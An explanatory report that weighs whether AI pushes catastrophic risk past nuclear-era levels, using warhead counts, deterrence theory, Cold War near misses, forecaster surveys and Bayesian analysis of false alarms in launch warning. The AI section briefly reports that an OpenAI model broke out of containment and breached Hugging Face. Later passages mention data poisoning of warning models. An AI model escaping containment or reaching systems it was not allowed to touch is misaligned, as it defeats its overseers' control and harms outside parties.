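# Does AI raise global catastrophic risk above nuclear-era levels, and can existing institutions manage it?

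## What does "above nuclear-era levels" mean?

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity within a few years. Since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, the main man-made risk of this kind has been nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer possible source of catastrophe. It might cause one without nuclear weapons, and it might also affect the chance of nuclear war, because armed forces are building it into the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. Whether AI has raised the risk "above nuclear-era levels" depends on which of these is meant and on how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and people who disagree about the answer are often measuring different things.

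### Arsenals and deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*).

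| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The world has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as it did at the peak, but the number of warheads is a poor measure of how likely anyone is to use one. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, and usable stockpiles are now growing again. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

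Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It means keeping an opponent from acting by making them expect too much harm or too little chance of success. Owning the bomb is not enough to deter a nuclear attack; a country must also be able to retaliate after absorbing one, which is called a second strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a commentator's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers could hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. By his estimate, even in ten separate, very strong shelters, each bomber would have roughly one chance in a million of surviving the opening attack. He listed six requirements for a second-strike force: it must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, pass the defenses there and destroy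 its target.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the theory to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. If two states could each destroy many of the other's weapons before launch, each would have a reason to strike first in a bad enough crisis, if only because it suspects the other of reasoning the same way. Two governments that would both rather avoid a war can therefore end up in one. Acton considers a perceived advantage as important as a real one. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike.

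Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to decide on and order nuclear use. The American version has some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Its designers follow an "always/never" rule, under which a president's launch order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes this as a difficult balance. To guard against false alarms, the warning network compares two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Only the president can order US nuclear use, a policy that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) dates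 in its written form to 1948.

That person may have very little time to decide. Launch on warning is a posture that allows a state to fire its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands, so that the attack cannot first destroy the missiles or cut their links to command. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Detection, assessment and the mechanical steps of launching use up part of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that some people outside the government question whether the United States should keep the option, because time pressure could lead to an accidental launch.

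### AI systems and agents

Analysts cannot count AI the way they count warheads, because AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that even scholars who think the comparison is useful acknowledge this difference. Large models, the systems that matter most here, are programs that can answer questions, write software and analyze data after training on vast amounts of text, code and images. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with little human direction, for instance by browsing the web, writing a program, running it and correcting the errors.

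By late 2026 the leading models do much skilled intellectual work, some of it better than people do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Axios that they were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Altman sells these models, but there is other evidence. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, 2026). In the same month leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, which would let AI systems help build their successors faster.

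### Three claims and one expression

"Above nuclear-era levels" can stand for any of three claims:

- AI's own routes to catastrophe are more dangerous than nuclear war.
- AI makes nuclear war more likely.
- Total risk today is higher than it was during the Cold War.

One rough expression holds all of them:

**total yearly risk ≈ m × N + A**

N is the yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe without AI. The factor m is what AI multiplies that chance by. A is the yearly risk that AI adds by other routes, such as helping someone build a different weapon of mass death, or an AI system acting against the goals of its makers. (The sum slightly overstates the total, because both disasters could strike in the same year. With risks well under 1% the error is negligible.)

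If C is the yearly risk during the Cold War, the claims become A > N, m > 1, and m × N + A > C. Any one can be true while the other two are false, as some invented figures show. Suppose C is 0.5% a year.

| N | m | A | Total | The only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.46% | AI's own routes are more dangerous than nuclear war |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.45% | AI makes nuclear war more likely |
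| 0.6% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.61% | Total risk is above the Cold War level |

Most writers on the subject take m to be above 1. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), expects AI to shorten the time for human judgment. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and about autonomous weapons hitting nuclear-related sites and provoking a nuclear reply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could threaten the ability to launch a second strike, because fast autonomous attacks could knock out command posts and AI-based intelligence could find missiles and submarines that depend on staying hidden.

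But m may also be below 1. If AI helped officers recognize a false alarm sooner, a war by mistake would become less likely, and quicker analysis could leave a president more of those ten minutes to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, accepts that armed forces adopt these systems to reduce uncertainty but expects corrupted data and brittle algorithms to replace it with new uncertainty. For now, the direct effect on launch decisions may be small in either direction. Because the systems are secret, outsiders can only assume what AI does in NC3, and Kristensen and Korda report the working assumption that it mostly does support jobs such as predictive maintenance, training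 and routine monitoring.

AI changes the total risk by (m − 1) × N + A. If m is 0.8 and N is 0.2%, AI removes 0.04 percentage points of nuclear risk a year, and it makes the world safer on balance only if A is smaller than that. So a person can believe without contradiction that AI will reduce nuclear risk and raise the total risk.

N is also changing, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), a bipartisan group of American specialists agreed unanimously that strategic stability had eroded and that the risk of nuclear use in war was increasing. They blamed China's buildup, Russia's hostility to the West, North Korea's new weapons, the growing cooperation among these states, and a slow American response. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened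 escalation risks* (2026) adds the breakdown of arms control and the fighting of May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles. Neither publication estimates the size of the increase. If they are right that the risk is rising, total risk could pass its Cold War level with AI contributing almost nothing, as in the last row of the table.

A is the hardest of the three to pin down. AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, so any figure for A rests on judgment rather than a historical record. It is also unclear where A ends and m begins, since a nuclear war launched by a president because of a faulty AI assessment could be counted under either. Respondents to a 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, disagreed on this boundary. Those who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued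 that it is becoming so entangled with every pathway that a catastrophe free of AI is hard to imagine. Others saw the non-AI dangers as substantial by themselves. The expression works only if m × N includes every nuclear war, whatever its cause, and A covers only the remaining AI-caused catastrophes. A survey question about any catastrophe that AI causes doesn't make this separation, so adding the answer to a nuclear estimate already raised on account of AI may count some of the same wars twice.

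### Years and thresholds

Forecasters usually give a cumulative chance, so many percent by 2045 or by 2100, while the expression needs a yearly one. If the yearly chance p stays the same throughout, the chance of getting through T years without the event is (1 − p)^T. That has to equal 1 − P, where P is the cumulative chance, so

**p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)**

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists several older polls with both multi-year and annual probabilities. In 2005, a panel of 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, which works out at 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 2.2% a year. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within fifty years at 29%, which is a lower annual probability, 0.68%, because the period is longer.

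Small yearly risks also accumulate faster than intuition suggests. The Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* illustrates this with a frequent flyer who takes a hundred flights, each with a 1% chance of a serious delay. The chance of at least one such delay is 63%, and a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war produces the same chance of war over a century. Treating p as constant is a simplification. Nuclear risk jumps in a crisis and falls afterwards, and AI risk presumably changes with what AI can do, so a yearly figure derived from a forecast for 2100 is an average that may not match the risk in any actual year.

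The choice of threshold affects the numbers even more. Williams and colleagues, who ran the largest survey of nuclear experts, define a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI survey, like other main forecasting studies, defines a global catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. With a little over eight billion people in the world, that is more than 800 million deaths, about 80 times the nuclear threshold. A nuclear war that killed around 80 million people, as the Second World War did, would exceed the nuclear threshold eightfold but reach only about a tenth of the AI survey's.

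Some studies set a lower bar for catastrophe, which produces alarming headlines. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone. Comparing such a result with a forecast of 10 million nuclear deaths makes AI look far more dangerous than nuclear war. Using an AI forecast that counts only disasters killing at least 10% of humanity biases the comparison the other way, because the AI disaster then has to be some eighty times as deadly as the nuclear one to count.

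## How dangerous has the nuclear era been?

*Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recounts that when nuclear weapons were new, many people feared nuclear war would soon break out unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control. Governments did neither, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That record alone can't settle how large the danger was, because luck could also explain it. Researchers therefore also study near misses, which are accidents, false alarms and crises that could plausibly have led to nuclear use. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) lists thirteen between 1962 and 2002.

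### Five near misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 began when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. At its height, American forces dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had told Moscow it would use such charges, but nobody passed the message to the submarine commanders. B-59 carried nuclear torpedoes and could not reach the general staff. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and wanted to fire. On B-59 three senior officers had to agree to a launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders from Moscow. On the squadron's three other submarines, a launch would have needed the agreement of only the captain and the political officer.

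On October 27, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane returning from collecting air samples at the North Pole lost its bearings under the northern lights and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it. The US Air Force sent two fighters from Alaska, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles, to escort it home. Either pilot could physically have fired one without the president's order. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, did not learn that the U-2 was missing until more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to President Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

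On November 9, 1979, NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, set off a false alarm while testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation got onto the live warning display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the operators could not dismiss it as a local glitch because it had all the signs of a full-scale strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and it appeared at other command posts too. Ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which a president would run a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

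*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter on the incident. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds, officers saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no missiles. An emergency conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. Brown also wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that the bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

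On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused a false alarm of a missile attack. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages reporting that 000 missiles had been launched, and the fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Commanders took no further action because the sensors showed nothing unusual. Three days later, the same error set off a second alert.

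One of these alarms produced the best-known story of the period. William Odom, a military aide, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report more than 200 Soviet missiles in flight, and then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to decide. He was a minute away from calling him when Odom rang a third time to say that no other warning system had seen a launch. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979; Chatham House and Kimball date it to June 1980. (A figure of 2,200 fits June slightly better, given the stray 2s.)

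On the night of September 25, 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering a supervisor's shift at the control center, had instructions to tell his superiors immediately because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He thought five missiles were far too few for a surprise attack, and the system could not find their exhaust trails. He reported that the alarm was false, then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. Petrov later suggested that the satellite had picked up reflected sunlight. According to another Chatham House study, he also knew from experience how patchy the warning system was.

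In the last of the five cases, the radar worked properly. On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. To them, the rocket looked much like a Trident missile fired from a submarine. Within minutes President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open. According to the Nuclear Museum, this is the only known time that a Russian leader has activated it. He and a general followed the track for several minutes until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia. A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that judgment, because officials in Moscow quickly realized the mistake and stood down.

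### Luck or good safeguards?

Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring overall. He told Carter that people had made mistakes, but that the system corrected errors before they spread and human judgment could override the computers. After the chip failed the following June, he warned that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert, but he still saw no chance of anyone taking an irreversible step.

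The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees. He treats these alarms as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some technologies have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee all the ways they might fail, and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Accidents are normal in such systems, however careful the operators are. Safety measures can also cause accidents because they add parts. The false attack warning of 1979, for example, came from a test of the warning computers. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sagan's case, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or if there had been a serious political crisis. Sagan also thinks that officials learn too little from such events because they blame a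 chip or a careless operator. They did, however, learn enough to keep NORAD's fighters on the ground in June 1980.

Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of the Chatham House study, gives luck a larger role. His paper *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A government that credits its skill for a lucky escape has little reason to avoid the next crisis.

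Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that almost none came close to nuclear use. With rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were prudent. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, likewise finds that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Defense Priorities credits deterrence for this restraint. Schelling, the theorist of crisis stability, was so confident in deterrence that shortly after the missile crisis he told the film director Stanley Kubrick he could think of no plausible path to nuclear war (Katzenstein, 2025, *The Missiles of 1962*).

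But by Katzenstein's account, Kennedy and Khrushchev both came to fear an inadvertent war more than they feared each other during the 1962 crisis, and that fear pushed them to settle. Schelling had found that kind of accident implausible. Fear might also work less well on other leaders. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many newer nuclear powers have authoritarian rulers with few institutions to restrain them. She expects overconfidence and three other common biases to affect their decisions more than theories of rational deterrence allow.

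Tertrais is more convincing on the 1979 alarm, when independent sensors exposed the error within a minute, than on B-59, which had no second sensor to consult and no line to Moscow. The evidence from the submarines is mixed, however. The captain of another submarine, B-130, also readied his torpedoes, but mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for reluctance. An outcome can also depend on both prudence and luck. Arkhipov and Petrov both showed good judgment, and it was partly luck that they were on duty.

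### What 81 quiet years can prove

If the yearly chance of nuclear use in war has been a constant p since 1945, the chance of 81 years without any is (1 − p)^81. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance, so the largest p they would accept is

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%**

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
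| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

The record makes a risk of 5% or 10% a year very hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence against anything below 2%. At 1% a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear use is still about 45%. Someone who in 1945 thought 0.1% and 1% equally plausible should now favor the lower figure by only about two to one. These limits are for any use of a nuclear weapon in war. The limit for a nuclear catastrophe must be lower, since some uses would kill fewer than 10 million people, but nobody knows what share of uses would.

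A few crises may account for much of the risk. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) acknowledges in *The Danger of False Peril* that this estimate may have been too pessimistic. If one in three was right, and the war would have been nuclear, the crisis carried as much risk as 81 years at a constant 0.5% per year.

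Another way to estimate the yearly risk from near misses is to multiply the number of incidents per year by the chance that an incident ends in nuclear use. Chatham House's thirteen incidents over 81 years come to about one every six years. The yearly risk was about 0.16% if each incident had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, and 1.6% if each had a 10% chance. In effect, Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree about the chance per incident. The historical record is also little help in estimating it, because thirteen incidents in a row without nuclear use would have had a probability below 5% only if the average chance was above about 21%.

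Another problem is that only survivors can study the record. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be here to record it, so the absence of such a war is almost no evidence that one was unlikely. A war that killed 10 million people, or even 800 million, would have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of wars that size is real evidence that they are not frequent. Near misses largely escape this problem because people live through them, but governments keep many of them secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that the public list is therefore incomplete and biased, and that a fuller one could help set a lower bound on the risk.

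### What forecasters think

Governments act on estimates of nuclear risk whether or not anyone writes them down. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how Kennedy's advisers split during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the option least likely to end in disaster. The size of that risk mattered a great deal to their argument.

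Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree in the field. The surveys ran in two rounds between March and August 2024, and the median participant spent nine hours on them.

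The median expert estimate was 5% and the median superforecaster estimate was 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, the expert figure is 0.24% a year and the superforecaster figure is 0.05%. The experts disagreed a lot, however, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1% to 18.5%, or from 0.05% to about 1% a year.

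Disagreement over luck and deterrence does not clearly explain that spread. Experts who considered deterrence inherently fragile gave higher forecasts than those who thought it could be robust, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the pattern was reversed among superforecasters. Participants also guessed the median expert's answer. The third of experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of 25%, against 2% for the third who guessed best. Some of the highest forecasts may therefore come from people who misjudge what their colleagues think, though there is little evidence that people who guess their colleagues' views well are also better at forecasting events decades away.

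Participants also estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how much each event would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. The table shows the median estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: effect on risk | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | ×4 | 0.5% | ×6.7 |
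| Nuclear launch in the false belief of being under attack | 1.3% | ×3 | 0.1% | ×3 |
| Russia–US fighting with 500 deaths | 5% | ×3.1 | 1.8% | ×2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | ×2.3 | 19% | ×1.9 |
| A non-state group gets a nuclear weapon | 1% | ×2 | 0.3% | ×1.8 |
| Iran gets a nuclear weapon | 25% | ×1.5 | 30% | ×1.2 |
| India–Pakistan fighting with 500 deaths | 20% | ×1.4 | 6.5% | ×1 |

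Taiwan stands out because participants thought an invasion was both fairly likely and very dangerous. Williams and colleagues report that participants still considered Russia and NATO the most likely source of a catastrophe, with 26% of the risk. Experts thought a launch on a false alarm was thirteen times as likely as superforecasters did. Some events that worry strategists, such as submarines becoming easier to detect or a single weapon exploding by accident, did not change the median forecast. About 15% of participants thought an accidental explosion would lower the risk by frightening governments into action.

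The sample has gaps that matter for this subject. The survey was only in English, and very few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas. Most of the experts worked in universities or think tanks, not in government or the armed forces. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, which may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast the next two decades.

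Earlier forecasts, most of which Williams and colleagues collected for comparison, cover events of very different sizes.

| Year | Forecasters | Event | Median, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear conflict deadlier than World War II | 0.45% |
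| 2022 | 12 nuclear-risk experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | 0.11–0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | 0.05–0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 0.05% |

The 2015 figure is uncertain because Williams and colleagues give that poll's median as 5% over 25 years (0.2% a year) in one place and 6.8% by 2030 in another. Only the 2005 forecast has run its full term. Its ten years passed without a nuclear attack, which is consistent with a forecast of 20%.

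The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The nuclear experts gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4%. Superforecasters in 2024 put almost the same yearly risk on a war that kills 10 million people as those in 2022 put on one that kills about 800 million, even though any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. The two groups were not the same people, and opinions may have shifted in between, but small differences between forecasts like these probably deserve little weight.

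A more recent estimate falls in the same range. The forecaster Nate Silver assumes a yearly risk of about 0.35% for large-scale nuclear war, which Katzenstein (2025) considers reasonable. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in 200 years is about 50%.

The baseline is so uncertain that AI's effect on nuclear risk would be hard to detect. If AI doubled the experts' estimate of 0.24% a year to 0.48%, the new figure would still fall well inside the range given by the middle half of those experts. The doubling would also take a very long time to show up in the historical record, because the chance of 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe is 82% at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one.

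## How does AI change nuclear warning and launch decisions?

The historical record can't show whether AI has changed the risk of nuclear war, so people argue about how AI could affect a decision to launch. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says it might do so through its use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and in conventional forces. Russia's Poseidon, for example, is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate by itself once deployed. Most of the public debate is about NC3, because states use it to work out whether they are under attack and how to respond.

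### From sensor to launch order

In 2021 a US government commission on AI wrote that when armed forces find and hit a target, data usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. The commission expected AI to automate some of these steps and eventually to replace the series with something more like a web. The commission was describing combat in general, but a launch on warning follows the same pattern. Each person in the series might notice a mistake, as Petrov did in 1983.

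American commanders say openly that they want AI but have said little about where they use it. General Cotton said in October 2024 that it gave his forces "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes both men as evidence of a rush to adopt AI. According to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Correll has also described AI as part of a wider modernization that includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But Strategic Command has many jobs besides watching for missiles, and neither commander said that AI helps judge whether an attack is real.

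The table follows the American procedure, which is the best documented.

| Step | What happens | AI in use or under discussion | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles | Software that recognizes threats in sensor data | Whether any state's missile warning already depends on it |
| Assessment | Officers compare the sensors and judge whether the attack is real | Strategic Command uses AI to interpret data | Whether that includes live attack warnings |
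| Conference | Commanders and advisers brief the president | Software that merges many sources into one picture | How much AI-made material would reach the president |
| Options | The president hears what the possible responses are | Software that proposes responses and targets during an attack | Whether anyone has built this for nuclear use |
| Authorization | The president decides, and proves his identity with a code | None announced; US policy requires a human decision | What states without a published policy intend |
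| Transmission | Officers send a coded order, and crews check it and fire | Closer links between nuclear and conventional networks | How much software the two will share |

A mistake is more dangerous the later it enters the decision process. If software wrongly reports a missile at the detection step, officers can still check the report against other sensors. But if software omits the most cautious response from a list of options, the president may be the only person left who could notice, and would have only a few minutes. AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is assumed to do mostly maintenance and training, which is reassuring for now, but the proposals to have AI generate response options would put it close to the launch decision.

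### How much an alarm proves

The value of a warning depends on how often the system is wrong and also on how likely an attack was in the first place. An invented example shows how much the second of these matters. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm per 10,000 days, which is about one every 27 years. If p is the chance of an attack that day, d the chance of detecting one and f the chance of a false alarm, then Bayes' rule gives

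**chance that an alarm is real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))**

Over a billion such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. So only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms, or about 1%, would be real, even though this is a very good warning system by most standards.

The table shows what happens if AI cuts false alarms tenfold, on an ordinary day and on a crisis day when the chance of attack is one in 1,000.

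| Day | Chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 10,000 days | 1% |
| Ordinary, with AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 days | 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10,000 days | 91% |
| Crisis, with AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 days | 99% |

On an ordinary day, cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%, so an officer should still assume that the alarm is false. The crisis raises that chance from 1% to 91% with no change in the equipment. Detecting more attacks hardly matters, because with the current false-alarm rate, 99% of alarms on an ordinary day would be false even if the system caught every attack.

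In a real crisis nobody knows p, so a president has to guess it, and a frightened president may guess too high. If the true chance of attack before the alarm is still one in a million but the president believes it is one in 1,000, he will treat an alarm that has a 1% chance of being real as though it had a 91% chance. AI that made sensors more accurate would not correct this error, and AI that gave leaders alarming intelligence about the enemy's intentions could make it worse.

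A second sensor helps much more if it fails independently of the first. If the original system gives an alarm in the crisis and an equally good second sensor sees nothing, the chance of a real attack drops from 91% to 9%. Roughly this kind of check protected the United States in 1979. But if the same AI model interprets the data from both sensors, a flaw in the model could make both wrong. Two agreeing sensors would then provide little more evidence than one, but the officers reading them might believe they had confirmation.

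### How AI could make mistakes more likely

The most common worry is that the speed of AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, as Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, told a forum in November 2026 (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Leaders lose time only if their own commanders use the speed to act sooner, or if the other side's forces move so fast that waiting seems dangerous. Otherwise, quicker analysis should give people more time to think, since AI doesn't make missiles fly faster. Kimball is concerned about the commanders, and warns that a faster pace of operations may leave people unable to oversee the decisions or the plans behind them.

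Automation bias is a more direct danger. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion, so operators under pressure may rely on it too much. Petrov doubted his computer's warning because it reported only five missiles. An officer who sees only "97% likely" on a screen, and can't tell how the software arrived at it, has much less information that could raise such doubts.

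Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's AI center, similarly fears that software merging many sources into one picture could give leaders false confidence in what they see. McDermott expects nuclear leaders to be affected by biases including the illusion of validity, a tendency to trust a judgment because the information behind it fits together well. Merging the data would make it fit together better whether or not it was true.

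AI models learn from examples, but no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train a warning model on test launches, exercises and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that large language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but mostly on tasks with plenty of data or a quick way to check the answer.

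It would also be very hard to prove that the software worked. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 days, engineers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. For one per 100,000 days, the improved rate in the example, they would need 820 years. Replaying old recordings would be much faster, but these contain only situations that have already happened. Any claim that AI has cut false alarms tenfold would therefore rely on simulations, or on using minor errors to estimate the rate of serious ones.

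An enemy might also use what Mennesson and Harjani describe as data poisoning, tampering with the examples a model learns from so that, for instance, it ignores a particular threat. The damage could stay hidden until a crisis. The secrecy and isolation that protect nuclear command, control and communications systems from intruders also make it harder for outside experts to check the software.

Finally, each side may react to the other's automation, and even AI outside NC3 could provoke a reaction. If one country uses AI to track another's missile trucks and submarines, the other may fear losing its ability to retaliate. Kimball expects a country in that position to build more weapons or to feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis. It might also switch to launch on warning, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

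Entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, makes this worse. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If a state used AI to attack one of these satellites to win a conventional battle, the United States could mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Russia's Iskander launchers pose a similar problem because they can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. AI software that made conventional attacks on shared systems look more likely to succeed would encourage such attacks, even if no state used AI in its nuclear weapons.

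### Could better warning buy time?

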